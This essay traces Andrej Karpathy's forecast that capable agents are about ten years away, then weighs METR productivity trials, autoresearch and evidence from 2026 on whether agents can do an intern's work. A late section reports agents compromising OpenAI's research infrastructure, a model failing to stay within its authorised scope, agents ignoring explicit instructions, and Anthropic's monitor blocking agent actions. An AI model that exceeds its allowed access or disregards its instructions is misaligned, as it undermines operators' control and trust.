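1 − 2^(−t/10)

This forecast gives about a 13% chance of AGI within two years, a 29% chance within five, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 20. Someone with this forecast could sensibly prepare for AGI in 2027 while betting against it. Lifland was in a similar position, with a median of 2032 and a 15–20% chance by 2027.

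In the Forethought essay, Ord suspects that a lot of disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who want action emphasise that AGI could arrive within a few years, while more conservative voices say 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both can be right. He adds that when someone names a year, most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

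### Did the title or the word "agent" cause it?

The word "still" in the episode's title makes it sound like news of a delay, and the title applies to AGI a figure that Karpathy first gave for agents. The title must have influenced the coverage, but similar coverage appeared under other titles. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away from matching* was about agents and still presented him as a sceptic of the hype. On Hacker News, where the title was also about agents, the interview got 932 points and 821 comments within about a day.

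Confusing agents with AGI probably did more harm. The forecast was bearish about agents, which companies had promised for 2025 and Karpathy put at 2035, but it was just a few years later than a typical forecast for AGI. Anyone who treated the two as the same could extend the disappointment about agents to AGI. Anyone who missed Karpathy's strict definition of an agent, which Willison pointed out the next day, could make the opposite mistake and conclude that no agent would do anything useful until 2035.

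### Altman's few thousand days

An earlier forecast by Altman comes close to a natural experiment. On 23 September 2024, in the blog post "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Three thousand days from then is December 2032, and four thousand is September 2035. Coogan and Zvi both read the phrase as about ten years. TBPN Digest says that investors cheered the forecast, although OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded and the digest cites no prices.

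Karpathy's forecast came thirteen months after Altman's and gave a similar number of years, but it sounded pessimistic. Altman was predicting superintelligence, which is harder to build than AGI, and promoting an idea that Karpathy was correcting. As Zvi put it, Altman meant there was no time to lose, whereas people took Karpathy to mean there was plenty. Expectations had also risen, which made ten years seem like a long delay. By January 2025 Altman was writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Brockman had announced the year of agents.

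I think this best explains the reaction, because it accounts for why the same length of time sounded bullish one year and bearish the next.

### Money that has to come back sooner

Investors had a further reason to dislike a later date. Someone who wants a return of 15% a year will pay about three times as much for a dollar of profit in 2027 as for a dollar in 2035 (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1). Data centres also lose their value quickly. A chip bought in 2025 that lasts five years will need replacing halfway through Karpathy's decade. TBPN Digest argues that the spending makes sense only if AI improves dramatically within three to five years, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. It cites François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, as saying that companies had committed more than a trillion dollars to this bet.

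Weber and Renbarger similarly wrote that the economics of generative AI depend on a promise of imminent change. On this view, Karpathy's forecast threatened the industry even though he was optimistic about the technology.

The argument works only if revenue from ordinary AI products can't cover the cost of the equipment. According to the digest, companies were spending $10 to $15 for each dollar of near-term revenue, but they spend that money once and the revenue comes in every year. Over five years, a dollar of annual revenue would add up to $5 if it stayed flat, or $31 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) if it doubled each year, before the cost of electricity and staff. Revenue could grow that fast without AGI if enough people paid for tools like Claude Code. Karpathy's remark about gobbling up what is being built suggests that he expected something like this.

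The small moves in share prices also suggest that investors in general weren't counting on AGI within two years. The need for early returns helps explain why people on X connected a research forecast with a bubble, but evidently few shareholders sold because of it.

### When ten years was a short timeline

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had described the change in expectations six months before the interview, in an essay titled "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (Toner, 2025). She wrote in the subtitle that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring.

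*First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* reproduces the post's opening, which recalls the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing because that could take just as long. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would happen in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Karpathy's forecast of ten years is a short timeline by these older definitions.

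Toner's best example is a 2016 post that takes 8,500 words to argue that there was a more than 10% chance of advanced AI existing by 2036. Nine years later, Karpathy said he expected it around 2035, and commentators called him a pessimist.

Forecasts on Metaculus changed similarly. Ord describes a chart on which the average forecast for AGI fell, over five years, from about 50 years away to about five. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026) reports a somewhat smaller drop, from a forecast of 2060 in 2020 to one of 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025. By either account, someone who said "ten years" in 2020 would have been far more optimistic than the typical forecaster on the site. Coogan noticed that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, which had long seemed extreme, now looked bearish.

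Outside the technology world, expectations may have changed much less. One forum commenter on Toner's essay had recently seen someone ask a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI models, but thought that people in technology might know just as little about physics.

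## How Karpathy's use of coding agents changed

In October 2025, Karpathy's most detailed evidence against agents came from programming, the job in which he could best judge them himself. He was building nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage from training the model to the web page where people chat with it. Training costs about $100 and takes four hours on eight rented graphics processors. Karpathy posted on X that Claude Code and Codex were "net unhelpful" for the project.

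### The missing component that wasn't missing

Karpathy told Patel that nanochat took him a bit more than a month. He wrote most of it himself, using a model only for autocomplete. He would go to the right place in the code and type a few letters, and the model would suggest the rest. He found this faster than describing what he wanted in English, which he called "too much typing".

His main example of a failure was the routine of his own that agents kept trying to replace, which combines results from the eight processors. Each processor has its own copy of the model and works through a different share of the text. It calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce its errors for each weight. The copies have to stay identical, so the program averages the eight gradients before it changes any weights:

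g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) ÷ 8

If four processors calculate 0.2 for a weight and the other four calculate 0.6, all eight use 0.4. Without this step, the program would soon be training eight different models.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a standard component for averaging gradients across processors called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). It starts exchanging gradients while the processors are still calculating the rest. In nanochat, Karpathy left DDP out and put his own routine in the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights. The models tried to add DDP anyway, which would only have repeated the work. Averaging eight copies of 0.4 gives 0.4 again, so the result would have been the same. Adding DDP would have made sense if the program had no such routine.

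The models also used outdated functions and filled his code with error handling he didn't need, as if nanochat were a commercial product. He could have cleaned this up, but didn't think the result would be worth the effort.

Agents did help with two parts of nanochat. One was the routine, non-critical code that writes a report on each training run. The other was a new Rust version of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Karpathy didn't know Rust well, but he had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two. Willison had a similar success when he told Claude Code to make nanochat's chat model run on an ordinary processor, and it kept trying until the model ran. In both the tokenizer and Willison's case, it was easy to check whether the program worked.

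### Why this lengthened his timelines

Patel connected this to forecasts of superintelligence. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think that AI will automate AI research, with perhaps a million copies of a model looking for small improvements to the next one. If agents are especially bad at writing the code this research needs, that process will start later. Karpathy agreed that this was a reason for his longer timelines. He said agents were not very good at "code that has never been written before", which is what people who build new models are trying to write.

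The phrase slightly overstates how new nanochat was, because only the way Karpathy had combined familiar techniques was new. Patel pointed out that the techniques were already in published papers, and asked why a model couldn't add one when told to. Karpathy answered that the models knew the techniques but couldn't fit them into his program, which had its own style and assumptions.

Zvi accepted most of this. He thought models were very good at code that people had written many times, poor at code with a new structure, and somewhere in between when examples were rare. He also agreed that people might be overestimating the progress of vibe coding, which he took as evidence that anything drastic was further off. But he presumed that Karpathy had unusually high standards and unusually difficult problems. He added that models that only answer questions and help find bugs can still speed up AI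 research a good deal, though not enough to start runaway self-improvement.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

A trial by METR had already found something similar among other experts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. These were large public projects, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and strict quality standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers measured

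S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and found that S was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. A job that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have brought the two-hour job down to 1 hour 36 minutes.

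The participants mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's models from before the summer of 2025. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models. The result fits Karpathy's experience with nanochat, since he also knew his code very well and cared about its quality. The programmers mistakenly believed they had saved time, which is a good reason to be careful with any programmer's account of how much AI helps, including Karpathy's later, enthusiastic ones.

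METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the raw results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and eight others that take 2 hours either way. AI would halve her total time from 36 hours to 18, but the trial would show no benefit if she left out the long task.

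METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people too. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR therefore called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) wrote that newer models "cause material acceleration", but the trial better supports the more cautious wording.

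*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for larger effects in the same data. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a big time saving, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to benefit most. The missing tasks affect these estimates too, but all three are far smaller than the gains enthusiasts were describing by then.

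### From autocomplete to English

Karpathy was one of those enthusiasts. On 26 December 2025, ten weeks after the interview, he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". *The guy who coined 'vibe coding'*, a news story about the post, quotes him as feeling that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools that had appeared over the past year. He thought failing to do so would show a lack of skill on his part. Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) quotes more of the post, including the many new things he thought a programmer had to master, such as agents, their memory and their permissions.

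Karpathy hoped for the tenfold gain but hadn't measured it. His working habits had already changed, though, as he explained in a post in early 2026. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. He had earlier found it annoying to type instructions in English, but now he programmed mostly that way, "a bit sheepishly". He called the shift the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming.

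He still complained that the agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, seldom asked for clarification and didn't object when they should. They might write 1,000 lines and then cut them to 100 as soon as he asked. He had complained about similarly bloated code in October. But he no longer saw simple syntax errors, and he compared the remaining mistakes to those of a hasty junior programmer. He advised people to watch the agents closely on any code that mattered.

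Karpathy thought coding agents mainly let him do more, and he put less weight on how much they sped him up. He could now take on projects that wouldn't have been worth the effort before, or that he hadn't known enough to do. METR's trials would miss this kind of benefit because they compared the time people spent on tasks they already planned to do. Karpathy also noticed that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand.

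By February Karpathy was describing the change in stronger terms. In an 8 February post that Garry's List quotes, he proposed the name "agentic engineering" for supervising agents while writing almost no code directly. In a 26 February post that Willison copied to his blog, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models, which could stay coherent and persist through long tasks.

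This makes the October agents sound worse than he said they were at the time. He had praised Claude and Codex to Patel, though he didn't use them for most of nanochat. The Decoder exaggerates in the same direction with a headline saying he called agents useless. His opinion did change a great deal, but he thought more highly of agents in October than either account suggests.

### Autoresearch

On 7 March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent run experiments on a small language model without supervision. He writes instructions in a plain text file, including what the agent should try and what it mustn't change. The agent then edits the training code, which is a single file of 630 lines, and trains a model for five minutes. The program measures the result on text that the model hasn't trained on, in bits per byte:

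(Σ −log₂ p) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

This score is the penalty from pre-training, calculated with a different logarithm and divided by the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better. Because the length is measured in bytes rather than tokens, an agent can't improve the score by splitting the text into longer or shorter tokens. If the score improves, the program keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour on one processor.

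The previous November, in a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that an AI system can practise a task well if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. Training a tiny model for five minutes meets all three conditions.

He then let an agent work on nanochat itself for two days. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) mentions two faults the agent discovered. The attention layers lacked a scaling factor, and one set of weights lacked regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Karpathy had tuned this code carefully but missed both.

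### How Karpathy checked the improvement

A program that tries 700 changes and keeps any that improve the result will keep some that did so only by chance. A five-minute run is also a poor guide to a long one, as a commenter on Hacker News objected, because a change might speed up early training but limit the model's final performance.

Karpathy had a reasonable answer to both problems. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent experimented on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy then applied the changes to one with 24. The time the larger model took to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The documentation on Mintlify defines this as the training time that eight processors need to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 sets of test questions. Chance improvements on the small model would probably have disappeared in this test, which used a bigger network,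 a full training run and a different score.

The test covered all 20 changes together, so some of them may have done nothing for the larger model. The measurement was also Karpathy's own, on his own leaderboard. At $24 an hour, the changes saved about $5 a run. Karpathy's own entries on the leaderboard had cut the time by 9%, from 3.04 hours to 2.76, in the week from 29 January to 5 February. The agent achieved slightly more in two days, even though it started from a program with less left to improve.

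The method also worked for Tobias Lütke, the head of the online-shop company Shopify, who told an agent to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Willison reports that the agent ran about 120 experiments and made the code 53% faster on its benchmark. Hundreds of programmers had already worked on Liquid over 20 years. Its 974 automatic tests let the agent discard changes that broke something. The task did not involve training AI, so how useful the method is depends more on having tests and a good way to score results than on the subject.

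### Tuning or research?

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods for automatically finding good model designs and settings. A commenter on Hacker News called autoresearch a reinvention of hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, such as the number of layers or how much each step changes the weights. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, a 2026 paper on such agents, explains that an agent offers little beyond the older tools if it only adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

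Karpathy replied that the comment was short-sighted, because the agent learns from each experiment and can change the code in any way. But he admitted that without more specific instructions it tended to do something like hyperparameter tuning, and that he had considered calling the project "autotune". For a second round, he told the agent to take ideas from modded-nanogpt, another project for fast training. This time it also wrote code for changes to the network's design, which it took from that project and which were new to nanochat. Some of them helped, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

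*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested the criticism directly. The researchers gave each method 24 hours on one processor and repeated every test three times. The older methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers had chosen, while the code-editing agents could change anything in the training file. The table gives some of the average results.

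| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, an older method | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, another older method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

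The results of the best agent and TPE each varied by about ten times the gap between them, so neither was clearly better. The agent could rewrite the code, but this gave it no visible advantage over TPE, a standard tool that could only adjust 14 numbers. Most of the improvement available in a day seems to have come from tuning, as the critics suspected. The comparison also favored the agents because it left out the time the language models took to generate their responses.

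CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of which settings work well, draws new ones from around it and adjusts the estimate after each result. In the combined method, Claude was given this estimate on about 30% of the trials and could suggest different settings. Ferreira and colleagues think the two complement each other, since language models can draw on knowledge of how neural networks usually behave but have trouble keeping track of many earlier trials. Two methods based on the smaller Qwen model were given the full history of crashes and still ran out of memory about as often as random search. The code-editing agent ran out of memory in 12% of trials with Qwen and 5% with the stronger Opus 4.6, so some of this weakness may disappear with newer models.

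### Which of his October claims survived

Karpathy's most practical claim in October 2025 was that agents weren't worth using on nanochat. Less than five months later, in March 2026, an agent improved nanochat, and the improvement passed a fair test. Karpathy had stopped preferring autocomplete even before that.

His claim about code that nobody has written before is harder to judge. In October he was deciding what nanochat should contain and how to arrange it so that other people could learn from it. In March the program already worked, and the agent only had to lower one number. No automatic score measures whether code is clear or teaches well. The rules of Karpathy's leaderboard also require improvements to be readable and "not too esoteric or hacky", which a person has to judge. In April he described the models' failure to simplify microGPT, which gave some support to his view that agents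 are weak designers.

The argument he had built on this claim, that AI would be slow to take over AI research, weakened further. Kahn quotes him as writing in March that all the leading laboratories would use agents for this kind of research and that "it's going to work". He imagined groups of agents testing ideas on small models and moving the best ones to larger models, with people contributing only if they wanted to. Such agents could speed up AI research without designing anything very original, because much of the work is trying variations and measuring the results.

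This is still some way from an AI that improves itself because, as Kahn points out, the agent was adjusting the training of a different and much smaller model. Karpathy admitted that the work is "a lot more complex at scale", since the training code for a leading model is vastly longer than 630 lines, but he considered this a matter of engineering. An 11% gain on a $50 training run is only modest support for that forecast.

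### Anthropic, and no new date

At the Sequoia event in April 2026, Karpathy again gave December as the turning point. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy said coding agents had been "kind of helpful" until then. On 19 May, Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team, where his stated purpose was to use Claude to speed up research. The job is close to what he had described in March, but on a far larger scale.

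Joining Anthropic also reduced the weight his praise deserves, because he lost the independence that had helped make him credible in October 2025. On 9 June 2026, three weeks after he joined, he wrote about the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". He said people could now ask for single-use apps, much larger sets of tests or huge research projects, and that his own demand for software was growing as a result. He may well be right, and he had been saying similar things since December, before he joined.

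The Decoder called his change of mind in early 2026 a complete reversal, which is a fair description of the change in how he programs. But his forecast was about agents that could replace an employee or intern, and in the later remarks quoted here he neither withdraws it nor gives a new date for those agents or for AGI. His move to Anthropic doesn't imply a new date either, since someone who expects capable agents in 2035 could still want to use Claude for research in 2026.

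## Whether agents in 2026 can do an intern's work

In October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview, Altman predicted that AI would be able to help with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and that a stronger AI researcher would follow by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first deadline. If OpenAI and Karpathy meant the same thing by an intern, it arrived nine years earlier than Karpathy forecast.

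OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few human interns could do those tasks, so the definition is demanding in this respect. But it still relies on people to specify and direct the work, and it doesn't require the system to remember what a researcher told it the day before, as Karpathy's intern would have to.

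OpenAI also found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent could need that much help and still meet the intern standard, because most managers expect to correct an intern at least once a day. OpenAI didn't report whether people had to make the same corrections the following week, which matters more. Its figures are also preliminary. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, and the data stop in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

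By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. eWeek cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. The work is also expensive. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

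Karpathy said he would look at call centres for the first signs of AI replacing employees. A small-scale equivalent at OpenAI is the technical help that its researchers used to get from other teams. Posts in one of the main support channels fell during 2026, several teams saw fewer people at their office hours, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to have taken over a real part of somebody's job, although the people asking for help were AI researchers with questions about their own company's software. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

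### Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

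An agent at AL4 is quite close to a good intern. By Anthropic's figures, agents had reached AL4 for about a quarter of the work and AL5 for none of it. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so most of the rest was at AL3, where people still directed the agents closely.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged using its own models as the raters. A model may be too generous about work done by another copy of itself. If it had wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level, the true figure would be nearer 20% than 26%. Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, unless the later ratings were more generous. But much of an AI company's work is code with automatic tests, which suits agents unusually well, so Anthropic's figure may not hold for other companies.

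Anthropic had already considered a question very like Karpathy's in its February 2026 risk report. It argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

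### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but gets access to their models, then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI had caused most of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

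The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

Two published numbers come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Suppose that a share s of the work behind this progress became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change. The overall speed-up would be

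1 ÷ (1 − s + s/12)

which gives 1.9 when s is about 0.52. But the other 48% of the work would then take up 92% of everybody's time. Some of that could be time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Still, people who spend nine tenths of their time on work that AI hasn't sped up are unlikely to be 12 times as productive, so the estimates are probably too high. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial made the same kind of mistake when they thought AI had saved them time and it had cost them time.

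METR also found that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. An intern wouldn't make such contributions either. METR's findings are therefore good evidence that agents are valuable when experts direct them, but they don't show how well agents would work for an employer with less expertise.

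### Two research projects without supervision

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less direction. They used the research questions from two papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resemble its training data. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the scientists who wrote each paper could judge the results as experts.

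Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web. It did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired its computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a finished document. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

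The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small and weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but rarely reconsidered the design of the study.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't depend on one model. However, the researchers hadn't tested GPT-6 Astra. Models also designed useless AI tests for Kinniment and colleagues, which suggests a similar weakness in judgement.

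Most interns couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, so the rejections don't show that agents fall short of an intern. But the agents also failed at things a manager would expect an intern to get right, at least after one reminder. They ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. Both wrote papers over the nine-page limit, which the conference would have rejected unread. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

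### Computer use and office work

Karpathy complained that agents couldn't operate a computer as an office worker does. OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks published in June 2026, supports him. The best system fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, or about one in five. An agent that fills in an expense form correctly but doesn't submit it hasn't fully completed the task, so the systems may have done useful parts of many of the tasks they didn't finish.

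The June score may already be out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach top scores within months on tests that researchers had meant to be difficult for years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose steeply within six months. Agents can already do some ordinary computer work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents used a browser to send their drafts to review websites and collected the replies from an email account.

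Scientists' use of Claude offers some evidence about office work outside programming. Anthropic classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026 by type of task and compared them with how researchers usually spend their time. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

| Task | Share of Claude research sessions | Share of researchers' working time |
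|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| Writing and communication | 32% | 16% |
| Collecting data | 11.5% | 28.6% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 7.1% |

A research assistant might well do these jobs, and people evidently find Claude useful for two of them. Collecting data is a large part of research but a small part of what scientists ask Claude to do, probably because much of it happens in a laboratory or in the field. The figures don't measure how well Claude did the work or how much of it the scientists had to redo. Many of the sessions were conversations in which a person asked for one thing at a time, and an intern who needed a new request for each paragraph would save an employer much less than one who could work independently.

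### Whether an employer could trust them

An intern has to be trustworthy, because the job comes with passwords and access to files. Karpathy didn't include trustworthiness in his list of gaps, but agents broke this kind of trust several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

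In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Part of the company's safety reasoning was that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This matters for the intern standard because a business wouldn't keep an intern who sometimes broke into other companies' systems, even if their work was excellent.

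The lapses came partly from progress on the other gaps, because an agent that can barely use a computer can't do much damage with one. OpenAI published its intern claim and a warning about such dangers over the same weekend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

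Figures from Anthropic give a rough idea of how often agents need stopping. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. If both numbers cover the same agents, an agent working around the clock would have averaged about 1,075 decisions a day and had one blocked roughly every 44 days, or about twice in a 2,000-hour working year.

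Two blocked actions a year would be tolerable if they were as trivial as opening the wrong folder, but alarming if one of them would have published customers' card details. The rate also leaves out anything the monitor missed. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer automatic review, and about 50 of these went to human reviewers. Anthropic can afford this arrangement, but the bakery would have to buy supervision from somebody else.

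Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' logs for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing, and found none. The agents had started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the experiments contradicted them. So an agent can report its work honestly and still disregard the limits on what it may do. An employer can reduce the risk of an agent exceeding those limits by giving it very little access. The bakery's owner, for example, could let it issue refunds and nothing else. But many of the jobs people give to interns require wider access.

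### How forecasts moved

During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others involved in *AI 2027* moved their forecast dates later. In the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update, in April 2026, he and Eli Lifland moved their median dates earlier. They now estimate that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system moved earlier, from June 2033 in November 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. Their median for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", moved later, to August 2028.

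A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a far later date. The median expert put AGI at 2050, and the institute's superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held both median expert views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their date for even odds would be later. The institute thinks, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

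All of these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi wrote that the report had persuaded many people to shorten their timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor.) He changed his own view only slightly because he had already expected something similar. He was surprised that others were surprised, and mentioned that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

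Zvi also wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is uncertain because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges, by his account, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and it may apply only to well-specified tasks. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle, although METR saw no convincing evidence of one that would take effect within 12 months. He also accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on internal models that outsiders can't test.

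These dates differ largely because people are forecasting different things. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has an intern for well-defined research, and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Requiring success in every occupation makes the date much later. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each by a certain year. If the occupations were independent, the chance of AI meeting it in all of them would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In practice, progress in one occupation goes with progress in others, so the effect is smaller, but the date still depends on the hardest occupation. Someone could expect good AI interns in 2028 and this form of AGI in 2045 without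 contradiction.

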